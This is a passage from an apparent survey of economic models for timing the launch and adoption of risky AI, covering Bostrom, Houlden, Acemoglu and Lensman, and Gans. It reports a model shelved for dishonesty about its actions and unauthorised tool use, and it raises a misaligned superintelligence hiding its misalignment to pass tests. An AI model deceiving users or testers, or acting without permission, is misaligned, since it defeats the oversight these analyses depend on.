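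|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 9 months |
| 20% | none | 3 months | 2.1 years |
| 50% | none | 9.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 16 years | 3.7 years |

Slow and fast progress both favour an early launch, for different reasons. If progress is slow, a year of waiting means more deaths and hardly reduces the risk. At a starting risk of 50 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if k, the rate of progress, is above 0.024. If progress is fast, the planner wants a much safer system but gets it quickly. From the same starting risk, the longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, when k is about 0.08.

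Launching a few years before or after the best date makes little difference. With k at 0.1, launching immediately at a 50 percent risk gives people 700 more years on average, and launching at the best date, after 9.5 years, gives them 899. Launching five years too early gives about 856, which is 5 percent less than the best date gives, and launching five years too late gives about 872, which is 3 percent less.

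An error in k does more harm. Suppose the planner believes that k is 0.1 and fixes a launch date 9.5 years away, but k is really 0.02. The risk on that date will be 41 percent instead of the expected 19 percent. A planner who waits until the measured risk falls to a threshold avoids part of this error and can notice it early, because the measured risk will fall more slowly than forecast. Nobody knows what k is for superintelligence. A forecast in which the danger shrinks each year, with no specific research result to explain the decline, is probably based on the passing of time rather than on safety work.

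Bostrom's death rate also overstates how many people would die during a wait. If 2.5 percent of people died each year, a fifth of the population would be dead after 9.5 years. Elsewhere he reports that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of the deaths come late in that period, and the waiting rule depends only on the death rate around the time of launch. Even if ageing raises that rate to 1 percent for the people now alive, using 1 percent instead of 2.5 lowers L from 19 to 8 percent when k is 0.1, and lengthens the best wait from a 50 percent risk from 9.5 to about 18 years.

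### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds other considerations to the basic rule one at a time. The table shows the results for a starting risk of 50 percent, a k of 0.1 and his death rate of 1/40.

| Each row adds to the one above | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 9.5 years | 19% |
| Discounting at 3 percent a year | 11.6 years | 16% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 26% |
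| Aversion to risk over lifespans | 8.5 years | 21% |

Discounting changes the threshold to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + k). It delays the launch because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that success would bring, while a death in the next few years still counts almost in full. The effect is largest when progress is slow. With k at 0.01, a planner who does not discount launches at once, while one who discounts at 3 percent waits 29 years.

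The better life would be after launch, the earlier the planner should launch, because each year of delay is spent in the worse life before it. But even if life after launch were infinitely good, the planner in this example would wait 3.4 years, until the risk had fallen to 35 percent, because the extra safety raises the chance of reaching that life.

How much better life becomes after launch also affects whether discounting lengthens or shortens the wait. If life is no better than before, discounting at 3 percent lengthens the wait from 9.5 to 11.6 years. If life is twice as good, the same discounting shortens the wait from 9.3 to 6.7 years, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

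In the last row, Bostrom allows for caution. In the earlier rows, a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40 years, before discounting. He replaces this with an estimate from health economics, in which the value of a lifespan grows with its length to the power 0.74. Doubling a lifespan then multiplies its value by 1.67, and the launch moves later.

Someone with these preferences would still take a large risk of death, accepting up to a 40 percent chance of dying today in exchange for doubling their remaining life. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept such a bet at 50 percent, and many would surely refuse it at 30 percent too. If so, they are more cautious than the model assumes, and the best launch date for them is later.

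### When the finished system is easier to make safe

The rule so far assumes that k never changes. Bostrom argues that safety research will go much faster once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. He expects progress to be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, moderate for several years, and very slow after that.

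This makes a pause between finishing the system and releasing it more valuable than the same delay earlier on. Rearranging the basic rule shows that, at a given risk P, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if k is above (m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁)/P. This threshold is 0.10 at a risk of 20 percent and 0.46 at a risk of 5 percent. As the system becomes safer, progress must speed up to justify more delay, but Bostrom expects it to slow down.

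Suppose, with invented figures, that a finished system has a risk of 20 percent. In the first four months k is 3, so the risk falls to 7.4 percent. Over the next year k is 0.7, and the risk falls to 3.7 percent. After that, k drops to 0.1. At a risk of 3.7 percent, waiting longer is worthwhile only if k is above about 0.64, so the planner should launch after a pause of 16 months. In Bostrom's own scenarios, the best pause is also usually months or a few years.

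If the planner can also speed up development of the system, doing so is often best in these models, because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It works only if safety research speeds up once the system exists and the developer can then pause, and either condition may fail. If rivals leave no time for a pause, a developer who hurried has missed the slower safety progress that would have come before the system was finished, and doesn't get the period of rapid progress either.

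Looking only one year ahead can also mislead a planner when k varies. If progress is slow this year but will be fast next year, a planner who follows the rule for a constant k may launch now, even though the benefits of waiting two years would far outweigh the losses from delay. An appraisal that considers only a short extension of the current deadline will miss those benefits, so the planner has to compare whole schedules.

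### Launching on test results

Safety work can make a system less dangerous and also reveal how dangerous it is. Bostrom separates these two effects in a further model. The planner does not know the risk of the finished system, which is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, for an average of 50 percent. Research reduces the risk as before, and the developers run a test each time the remaining risk falls by a fifth. A system with a risk of 30 percent fails a test 30 percent of the time.

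After each test, the planner revises the probabilities using Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the risk levels that made the result likely. By the first test, research has reduced the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers the planner's estimate to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. Research alone would have reduced the average to 32 percent by the second test, but the estimate is 13 percent after two passes and 56 percent after two failures.

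The planner does not yet know what the tests will show, so no launch date fixed in advance can be best. The solution is a policy, which is a rule for whether to launch or wait, given the date and the test results so far. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that such a policy yields higher expected welfare than the best fixed date. Sometimes it shortens the expected wait, and sometimes it lowers the risk at launch.

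These tests are deliberately weak. They separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, because a system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten. Many passes are therefore much better evidence than one.

Developers can make the evidence unreliable by testing the same system repeatedly until it passes. A system with a risk of 80 percent fails most tests but has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one of five. A planner should be suspicious of a report that gives only the last result, or that records no change to the system between a failure and a later pass.

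The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that their results reflect how safe the technology is. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims conflict with those of its makers, would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment. Passing any number of tests would then be very little evidence that the system was safe.

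### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model a few weeks before the planned release. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was also less honest with users about what it had done, and worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

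NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's latest model "didn't quite meet the bar". A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI abandoned this model and turned to later ones. On 26 October it published the safety report for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether that model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving the earlier model, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Customers therefore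 waited at most seven weeks for a more capable model than the one they had.

Testing is valuable in Bostrom's model because it can change the decision, as the tests did here. The release of a successor is not enough to establish that the risk fell, which would require comparing the two models on the same tests of deception and unauthorised action. OpenAI also judged GPT-6.1 Astra partly against its predecessor. Such a comparison is much easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but it makes the accepted level of risk depend on how safe the previous model was.

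### Pausing when the benefit is growth

In Bostrom's models, waiting does great harm because people who might have lived for centuries die in the meantime. If the technology only makes people richer, waiting does much less harm. Houlden studied this case by adding a pause to Jones's first model, in which the planner chooses how long to use an AI that speeds up growth.

The economy grows at 30 percent a year while the AI is in use and at 2 percent before and after. If use began immediately, the AI would carry an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year. Safety work during a pause reduces this hazard. If the hazard falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, a pause of 5 years lowers it to 0.6 percent a year, and a pause of 13 years to 0.27 percent.

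Houlden originally found that a pause was worthwhile only when the hazard fell quickly and either the discount rate or the curvature of utility (γ) was low. In August 2025 he added a correction at the top of the piece, explaining that an error had made his program settle on a local optimum, a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. After fixing the error, he found that pausing was worthwhile in more cases. He left the original table of optimal pauses in place, so the table understates the case for waiting.

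When γ is 2, the discount rate is 2 percent and the hazard falls at a rate of 0.1, the best pause in this set-up is about 14 years. The planner then uses the AI for six years, compared with 2.4 years without a pause, because it has become safer. The total chance of extinction still falls, from 2.4 percent to 1.5 percent. Welfare rises by only about 1 percent because people with γ at 2 gain little from becoming very rich.

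Plotting welfare for every length of pause from zero to several decades would catch an error like Houlden's. A program that starts from no pause and searches in small steps can stop before it reaches the best length. Houlden also cautions that a pause does not make AI safer by itself. He assumes in his model that the hazard falls, but in practice someone would have to pay for the research to reduce it.

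### Who and what the calculation leaves out

The sharpest disagreement about Bostrom's paper concerns future generations. With a starting risk of 50 percent and a k of 0.1, the planner in Binder's model waits 39 years and launches at a risk of 1 percent, while the planner in Bostrom's basic model waits 9.5 years and launches at 19 percent. The results differ only because the two planners are trying to save different things.

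Haggstrom finds Bostrom's choice of standpoint surprising, because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows if only existing people count. The charge has some basis, since Bostrom writes that his analysis implies no policy and then offers his phrase about the harbour as a possible practical upshot.

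Bostrom told critics online that he does not necessarily endorse this standpoint, all things considered. He regards it as one possible part of a more complicated moral view, and thinks it useful to work out each part separately, as his earlier papers did for the interests of all future people. He added that governments care little about people in the distant future. Critics answered that climate policy looks decades ahead and that nuclear waste plans cover hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that countries spend far less on such things than on their present citizens, and often leave their debts to later generations.

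The launch date can move without this argument being settled, because even a small concern for future generations is enough to rule out most of the early launches. One critic reran the basic model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 50 percent starting risk and k at 0.1, they would then wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, and the risk at launch would be 7 percent instead of 19.

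Bostrom argues that people's concern for their children and other relatives roughly cancels out, because old people may want a later AI launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. Haggstrom objects that this argument covers only relatives who are already alive. He also doubts that most people value a very long life as highly as the model assumes. He expects that most would reject even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

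Other critics say that Bostrom gives too little attention to medicine. His main results assume that people will keep dying at today's rate unless someone launches a superintelligence. He examines what happens if death rates fall anyway, but he does not estimate how likely that is. In the example with discounting and a better life after launch, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 14.5 years if ordinary medicine achieves the whole reduction in mortality before launch. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch. He also considers the possibility that weaker AI makes the world more dangerous in the meantime. If the death rate doubled to one in twenty, the best wait in the same example would fall to 3.3 years.

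The models also give a failed launch a value of zero, which treats death as the worst possible outcome. Some critics argue that a superintelligence, or a small group of people controlling one, could make people's lives worse than death. Giving such outcomes any weight lowers the maximum acceptable risk for a launch.

Another problem is that people of different ages and circumstances want different launch dates. With a starting risk of 50 percent and k at 0.1, the basic rule implies that someone with ten years left to live should launch almost immediately, while someone with sixty years left should wait 13 years. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose, so a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner. This would expose the young to a risk that, by the same calculation, they should refuse.

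Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery does not fit well, because a surgeon normally asks for the patient's consent. Haggstrom points out that the paper does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes requiring at least the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

A related difficulty is that an average doesn't show how years of life are distributed among people. In a footnote, Bostrom says that P can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. On that reading, a choice between launching now and never launching would favour a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people, provided that the remaining 4 percent lived for 1,400 years. The average across the whole population would be 56 years, compared with 40 without the launch. Anyone who rejects such a launch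 needs a limit on what some people may impose on others, as well as a rule for maximising years of life.

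## Deciding how fast to adopt when evidence arrives with time

Even if nobody can make a technology safer, waiting may reveal whether it is dangerous. The planner can also choose a separate adoption date for each part of the economy. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, with generative AI as their main example.

### Many sectors and a possible disaster

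In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. Output grows at a rate g₀ with the old technology and at a faster rate g with the new one. The new technology may also turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The planner assigns probability μ to a disaster coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a hazard rate of h a year, and if not, the technology is safe forever.

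When a disaster strikes, every sector that uses the new technology starts to suffer annual damage equal to d times its output, where d varies by sector. The damage grows with the technology's output because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. The planner would then return these sectors to the old technology, but each has a probability η of being unable to switch back. For example, schools that rely on language models may be unable to remove them, even after learning that the models harm students.

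The disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so the planner can't prevent it and can only limit how many sectors are exposed when it comes. This also means the planner learns with time, even if no sector adopts.

### What quiet years show

A year without a disaster is more likely if none is coming, so each quiet year lowers μ. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a disaster shrink by a factor of e^(−h) each year:

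μₜ/(1 − μₜ) = μ₀/(1 − μ₀) × e^(−ht)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with μ at 20 percent and set h to 5 percent a year, so that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The initial odds are 0.25. After 20 years without a disaster, they are 0.25 × 0.37 = 0.092, which makes μ about 8 percent. After 40 years without one, μ is about 3 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman took their starting figure from a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10 percent, and doubled it to 20 percent to allow for lesser harms. Starting at 10 percent instead would have the same effect on the planner's belief as 16 years without a disaster.

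A quiet year reveals less when the harm would take longer to appear. If a dangerous technology took 50 years on average to cause a disaster, μ would still be 14 percent after 20 quiet years and 10 percent after 40. Some harms also have a minimum delay. Cancers caused by asbestos take decades to develop, so their absence in the first ten years was no evidence that asbestos was safe. An appraisal is probably ignoring these delays if it reports how many years have passed without an accident but not how many accidents a dangerous technology would have caused by then.

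### The adoption condition for one sector

Take a sector's output with the new technology this year as 1, and let s be what it would produce with the old one. When d is at least 1, so that damage would cancel out everything the sector produces, the planner should use the new technology there if

1 − s > μ × h × η × [ s/(ρ − g₀) + (d − 1)/(ρ − g) ]

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μ × h × η is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector unable to switch back. The bracket is the loss if that happens. Its first term is the value of all the output the sector would have produced after returning to the old technology. Its second term is the value of all future damage, less the output the sector still produces with the new technology. Dividing by ρ − g₀ or ρ − g turns a yearly amount that grows forever into its value today.

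Suppose the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, the old one at 2 percent, ρ is 4 percent and η is one half. The two technologies start equally productive. After 30 quiet years, s is 0.835, so using the new technology gains 0.165 this year. The chance of a disaster that traps the sector is 0.13 percent. If d is 2, being trapped loses 113 times this year's output, so the expected loss is 0.15. This is less than the gain, so the planner should adopt. If d is 3, the expected loss is 0.24 and the planner should wait.

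The condition compares gains and losses over a single year because a sector can switch back freely until a disaster strikes. With each year that passes without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's lead grows, so a sector that meets the condition once will keep meeting it unless a disaster strikes.

### The adoption curve

Rearranging the condition gives the highest damage that the planner should accept at each date:

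D = 1 + (ρ − g) × [ (1 − s)/(μhη) − s/(ρ − g₀) ]

Sectors with d below D adopt. In the published example, d is spread evenly between 1 and 5, so the share of sectors using the new technology is (D − 1)/4, bounded between zero and one. The table shows the result for two growth rates, which Acemoglu and Lensman chose based on forecasts of what AI and other automation could add to US growth.

| Quiet years so far | Belief in a disaster, μ | Adoption, 2.6% growth | Adoption, 3.8% growth |
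|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0 | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

At 2.6 percent growth, no sector should adopt for the first 18 years, even though the new technology is more productive from the start. Adoption then speeds up and is complete by about year 43. It speeds up because the damage the planner will accept depends on 1/μ, which grows faster as μ falls.

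Nearly all of this adoption depends on learning. If the planner learned nothing from quiet years and μ stayed at 20 percent, only 1 percent of sectors would have adopted by year 40. Sectors with d above 3.8 would never adopt, however large the new technology's advantage became.

At the start, a planner who follows the curve still faces an 8 percent chance that a disaster comes after the first sectors adopt, and a 2 percent chance that it comes after they all have. Waiting longer would reduce these chances, but the lost output would be worth more than the harm avoided.

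The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The new technology begins with no advantage and gains only 0.6 percent a year on the old one, so the planner gives up very little by waiting. If it were 20 percent more productive from the start, the first sectors should adopt in year 3 and the last in about year 35. If the two technologies started equal but the initial μ were 10 percent, adoption in year 30 would be 81 percent instead of 29 percent. If no sector could ever switch back after a disaster, adoption in that year would be 7 percent. The example shows that a long delay can be best, but its forty-year figure should not be applied to other technologies.

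### When faster growth slows adoption

The paper's most surprising result is that it may be best to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. In the table, more sectors should use the faster-growing technology at first, but the order reverses near year 22. By year 40, 78 percent of sectors should be using the slower-growing technology and only 30 percent the faster-growing one.

The reason is that damage grows with the technology. When ρ is 4 percent, damage that grows at 2.6 percent a year forever has a present value of 71 times its first year's amount. At 3.8 percent growth, the multiple is 500, about seven times as high. The gain from using the technology in year 30 rises only by a factor of two and a half, from 0.165 to 0.417 of its output. A short delay also matters less for a fast-growing technology, because most of its benefits lie far in the future and the planner will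 still receive them.

The result reverses if damage is smaller than the sector's output. If d is 0.2, the sector keeps 80 percent of its output after a disaster, so the planner will still want to use the new technology once it is 25 percent more productive than the old one. If the two start out equally productive, the new technology takes 37 years to gain that lead at 2.6 percent growth and 12 years at 3.8 percent. Faster growth shortens the period in which being unable to switch back does harm, so the planner should adopt sooner. But Acemoglu and Lensman note that when the size of the damage is unknown, any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

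The result also reverses if the damage does not grow as the technology improves. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman rerun the example with damage fixed at its initial level. Adoption is then much quicker, and faster growth speeds it up. They argue that the assumption of growing damage fits AI better, since people can do more harm with a more capable model. For other technologies, the planner has to find out whether improving the product also makes an accident worse.

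Even with large and growing damage, the result holds in the example only because growth is so close to the discount rate. The model requires growth, g, to be below the discount rate, ρ, since otherwise the future would be worth an infinite amount, and at 3.8 percent growth the gap is 0.2 percentage points. In year 30, the best level of adoption is 29 percent if growth is 2.6 percent, 40 percent if it is 3 percent, 30 percent if it is 3.5 percent and 14 percent if it is 3.8 percent. Faster growth therefore speeds up adoption when growth is low and slows it only as growth approaches the discount rate of 4 percent.

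The result no longer holds in this example if ρ is 5 percent instead of 4. Adoption in year 30 would then be 58 percent for the slower-growing technology and 89 percent for the faster-growing one, which would stay ahead until every sector had adopted. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, for any growth rate, there is a date after which raising the rate further reduces adoption. At 2.6 percent growth and their discount rate, that date is about 250 years away, two centuries after adoption is complete. Anyone who uses this result to argue for slowing a fast-improving technology should first check whether it holds at a slightly higher discount rate.

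### Why firms adopt too fast and in the wrong order

A firm that decides for itself uses the same condition as the planner but counts only the damage it would bear. If a disaster would cause damage equal to 4 times a sector's output and the firm would bear half of it, the firm adopts in year 29 at 2.6 percent growth, while the planner would wait until year 40.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the effect on the whole economy by assuming that firms bear the square root of the total damage, d. A firm then bears all of the damage when d is 1 but less than half when d is 5. In year 30, 92 percent of sectors use the new technology, compared with 29 percent under the planner.

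Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. The planner starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage to society, while firms start where it would do the least damage to them. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. If firms bear the least harm from the most dangerous uses, they adopt in exactly the reverse of the best order. Total adoption could then look reasonable while the wrong sectors were using the technology, so a regulator needs to track adoption in each sector.

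### What taxes and delays can repair

A tax on each year's use can correct both the speed and the order if the regulator sets it separately for each sector. Let f be the damage that the firm expects to bear. The right tax, as a share of the sector's output with the new technology, is

μ × h × η × (d − f)/(ρ − g)

This is the expected damage that the firm would otherwise ignore. For the firm above, with d at 4 and f at 2, the tax is 19 percent of output in year 30. With the tax, the firm waits until year 40, as the planner would, and by then the rate has fallen to 12 percent. The tax has to change every year as μ falls. The amount due falls to zero in the long run only if h is larger than g, that is, if evidence of safety accumulates faster than the potential damage grows.

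Such taxes require the regulator to know d and f for every sector. A uniform tax is simpler, but it only delays adoption without changing the order, so the firms with the least to lose still go first. It works perfectly if the firms that would bear the most damage would also cause the most. If that ranking is completely reversed, so that the firms that would bear the most damage would cause the least, the best uniform tax keeps every sector out until a certain date and then lets them all in at once. In the example with 2.6 percent growth, that date is year 35, which is 17 years too late for the safest sectors and 8 years too early for the most dangerous ones.

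The regulator can instead bar sectors with d above some level until a set date and let the others choose freely. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a small supervised trial. They prove that if every firm bears less than the full damage, some policy of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone. Unlike a uniform tax, a delay can change the order of adoption. But it treats all the barred sectors alike, so some start later than they safely could and others start too early. Combining a delay with a uniform tax therefore does better than either alone. The regulator still has to know roughly which uses are most dangerous. The European Union's AI Act, for example, singles out uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

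How well a tax works also depends on what firms believe. In the model, firms and the planner agree about μ, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, who can't observe their beliefs. In the example, a firm that was certain no disaster was coming would expect no damage to itself, so it would pay the tax and adopt in year 32, eight years too early. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a rule that doesn't depend on the developer's beliefs, under which the regulator can require a limited trial and then approve or withdraw the product.

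### Testing the assumptions

**Indifference to risk.** The planner in this model cares only about average output, which corresponds to a γ of zero. If a disaster in the example struck after every sector had adopted, half of the sectors would be unable to switch back, and their average damage would be three times their output. The total damage would exceed everything the economy produced, making consumption negative. A planner indifferent to risk can count this as a large negative value, but the utility functions in the earlier sections give no meaningful value for negative consumption when γ is above zero.

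A planner with a higher γ would probably hold more sectors back, since the same disaster hits them all at once. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner rejects the technology at a γ of 1.5 if the extinction hazard keeps rising with consumption, but tolerates much more risk when γ is 1 or less. Acemoglu and Lensman's dates are therefore better suited to harms measurable in lost output, such as disrupted production, than to threats to human survival.

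**Learning without use.** Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people may recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. It suits a hazard that researchers can study in a laboratory, or one that a few early users would reveal. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls it "lab learning" and shows that the recommended speed of adoption can change if only real use produces evidence. If the harm could only come from wide use, years in which hardly anyone used the technology are not evidence that it is safe.

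**The model assumes that wider adoption doesn't make a disaster more likely.** The chance is 20 percent even if nobody adopts. That makes sense if the disaster is the discovery of a harm that the technology always had the potential to cause. It makes less sense for an accident, which becomes more likely with each additional plant or laboratory. If wider use made a disaster more likely, slower adoption would prevent some disasters as well as limit the damage from the rest, which would strengthen the case for delay. But Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

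**Growth below the discount rate.** With a discount rate ρ of 4 percent, the model can't represent the 10 percent growth that Jones considers or the 30 percent in Growiec and Prettner. This limit comes from assuming that the new technology's lead and its potential damage both grow forever. A planner who expects a short burst of very fast growth needs a model in which growth eventually slows.

**Known damage.** The planner knows from the start how large the damage in each sector would be and learns only whether a disaster is coming. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that the model leaves out learning about the size of the damage, and asks what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates it. In the example, a regulator who took d to be 4 when it was really 2 would delay adoption in a sector from year 29 to year 40. Years without a disaster would never correct the mistake, because they don't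 show how bad a disaster would be.

The model also has a single country with a competent regulator. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that a rival with worse safety procedures might adopt first, and that regulation might push development into open-source projects that are harder to monitor. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) finds that when the regulator doesn't know what firms have learned, a limit on how fast firms can expand gives the best guaranteed outcome.

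### Whether better information later calls for more caution now

The reason for restraint in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that a sector may be unable to switch back. In many environmental problems, by contrast, people can vary how much of a harmful substance they use and cut back later, and the damage depends on how much has built up. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that the prospect of better science often leads people to use more of the substance today, although it seems natural that they would use less.

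Gollier and colleagues studied this question as an interpretation of the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing protection against serious or irreversible harm. In their model, people choose how much of a possibly toxic good to consume in each of two periods. Part of what they consume in the first period stays toxic in the second, and the damage is proportional to the total. The study compares two societies that face the same risk today, one of which will have better evidence about toxicity before the second period.

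Better evidence has two opposing effects on consumption today. The informed society will adjust its later consumption to the facts, so it expects to be better off on average and has less reason to cut consumption now. But its future is also more variable, because its later choices will depend on the evidence, and this gives cautious people a reason to consume less now.

Which effect is larger depends on how strongly people prepare for an uncertain future (prudence) relative to how much they dislike risk (risk aversion). The prospect of better information makes more caution optimal now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For the utility functions in the earlier sections, risk aversion at consumption c is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, which holds only when γ is below 1. At γ = 1 the two effects cancel, and above 1 the prospect of better information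 raises optimal consumption today.

Most economists use values of γ above 1, for which this model supports the precautionary principle only if the harm is irreversible. Gollier and colleagues represent irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove the substance faster than it decays. They then calculate an example with two possible levels of damage, in which the evidence can move the probability of the worse one from 50 percent to either 30 or 70 percent.

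- With γ at 0.5, the prospect of this evidence cuts consumption today from 10 units to 4. If people can't remove the substance, it cuts consumption to less than 2.
- With γ at 1, the evidence has no effect on consumption today unless people would want to remove some of the substance and can't, in which case they consume less.
- With γ at 2, people consume more today if the harm is reversible. If it isn't, the two forces conflict, and better evidence can either raise or lower consumption.

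This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher's result. In their problem, holding back today only keeps a later choice open. In the model of Gollier and colleagues, consuming less today also reduces the damage tomorrow, so the decision depends on how much people expect to need that reduction. The condition on γ matters for a pesticide or an industrial chemical that people can use in larger or smaller amounts, and much less for a release that nobody can undo.

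Anyone who argues that society should restrict a technology because scientists will soon know more should therefore also say which later choice the restriction would keep open. If society could cut back just as easily after the evidence arrived, expecting that evidence may be a reason to use more of the technology now.

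## Deciding how much to adopt when evidence comes only from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns about the danger whether or not anyone uses the technology. If evidence comes only from use, a planner who holds back learns nothing and will face the same gamble next year. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses among harms that are hard to assess before people use AI widely.

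### How much use is worth the evidence

Gans (2025) studies this problem in a two-period model. The planner chooses what share x of society uses the technology in the first period, and chooses again in the second. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and each unit then also does damage d, which is larger than b. Only a harmful technology can produce a warning, and it does so with probability x, so wider use makes a warning more likely. If no warning comes, the planner lowers the probability that the technology is harmful from μ to μ(1 − x)/(1 − μx).

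Take b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9. Without any evidence, the planner should adopt if μ is below b/d, or 25 percent.

Suppose first that society can undo adoption, so that a warning lets everyone stop. If the planner lets a share x use the technology now and everyone use it later unless a warning comes, expected welfare is

(x + β)(b − μd) + βμx(d − b)

The first part is the value of the gamble, which a share x takes now and everyone takes later. The second is the value of the warning, which arrives with probability μx and saves everyone a net loss of d − b. When μ is 30 percent, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But the technology has a 70 percent chance of being safe and yielding 1 in the second period, and that chance is worth 0.63 today. The planner should therefore adopt, for a net gain of 0.43.

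Setting x to 1 and welfare to zero gives the highest acceptable belief:

μ = (1 + β)b/(d + βb) = 1.9/4.9 = 39 percent

Gans's January 2024 draft has d − βb in the denominator, which would put the cutoff at 61 percent. The minus sign is an error, because the payoffs in the same draft imply d + βb.

If society can't undo adoption, a warning helps only the people who have not yet adopted. Expected welfare becomes

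(x + β)(b − μd) + βμx(1 − x)(d − b)

Wide use makes a warning likely but leaves few people to benefit from it, and narrow use does the opposite. The best share lies in between:

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2βμ(d − b))

At a μ of 20 percent, the best share is 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or 69 percent. It reaches 100 percent when μ falls to b/(d + β(d − b)), or about 15 percent, and below that everyone should adopt at once. As μ rises, the best share falls to 41 percent, then drops to zero at a μ of about 29 percent, where even the best plan is worth no more than never adopting. The draft puts this upper limit at 33 percent because it omits the comparison with never adopting.

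The table shows the best share of adoption in the first period. It compares these results with a case where the truth becomes known by the second period even if nobody uses the technology.

| Chance of harm, μ | Can undo, evidence with time | Can undo, evidence from use | Can't undo, evidence with time | Can't undo, evidence from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 69% |
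| 27% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 45% |
| 35% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a μ of 27 percent, the planner should let nobody adopt yet if evidence comes with time. If it comes only from use, 45 percent of society should adopt, even though adoption is irreversible and would be a losing gamble if it produced no evidence. Zero adoption is only a delay when evidence comes with time, since the planner will adopt later if the technology proves safe, but it means abandonment when evidence comes only from use, because no new evidence will arrive to change the planner's mind. Planners will therefore abandon some safe technologies without learning that they were safe.

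Gans also considers policies that reduce the damage, such as stronger cybersecurity. These make adoption more attractive but a warning less valuable, because there is less harm to avoid. When μ is 20 percent, lowering d from 4 to 2 would reduce the value of a certain warning from 0.54 to 0.18.

### Whether a small trial reveals anything

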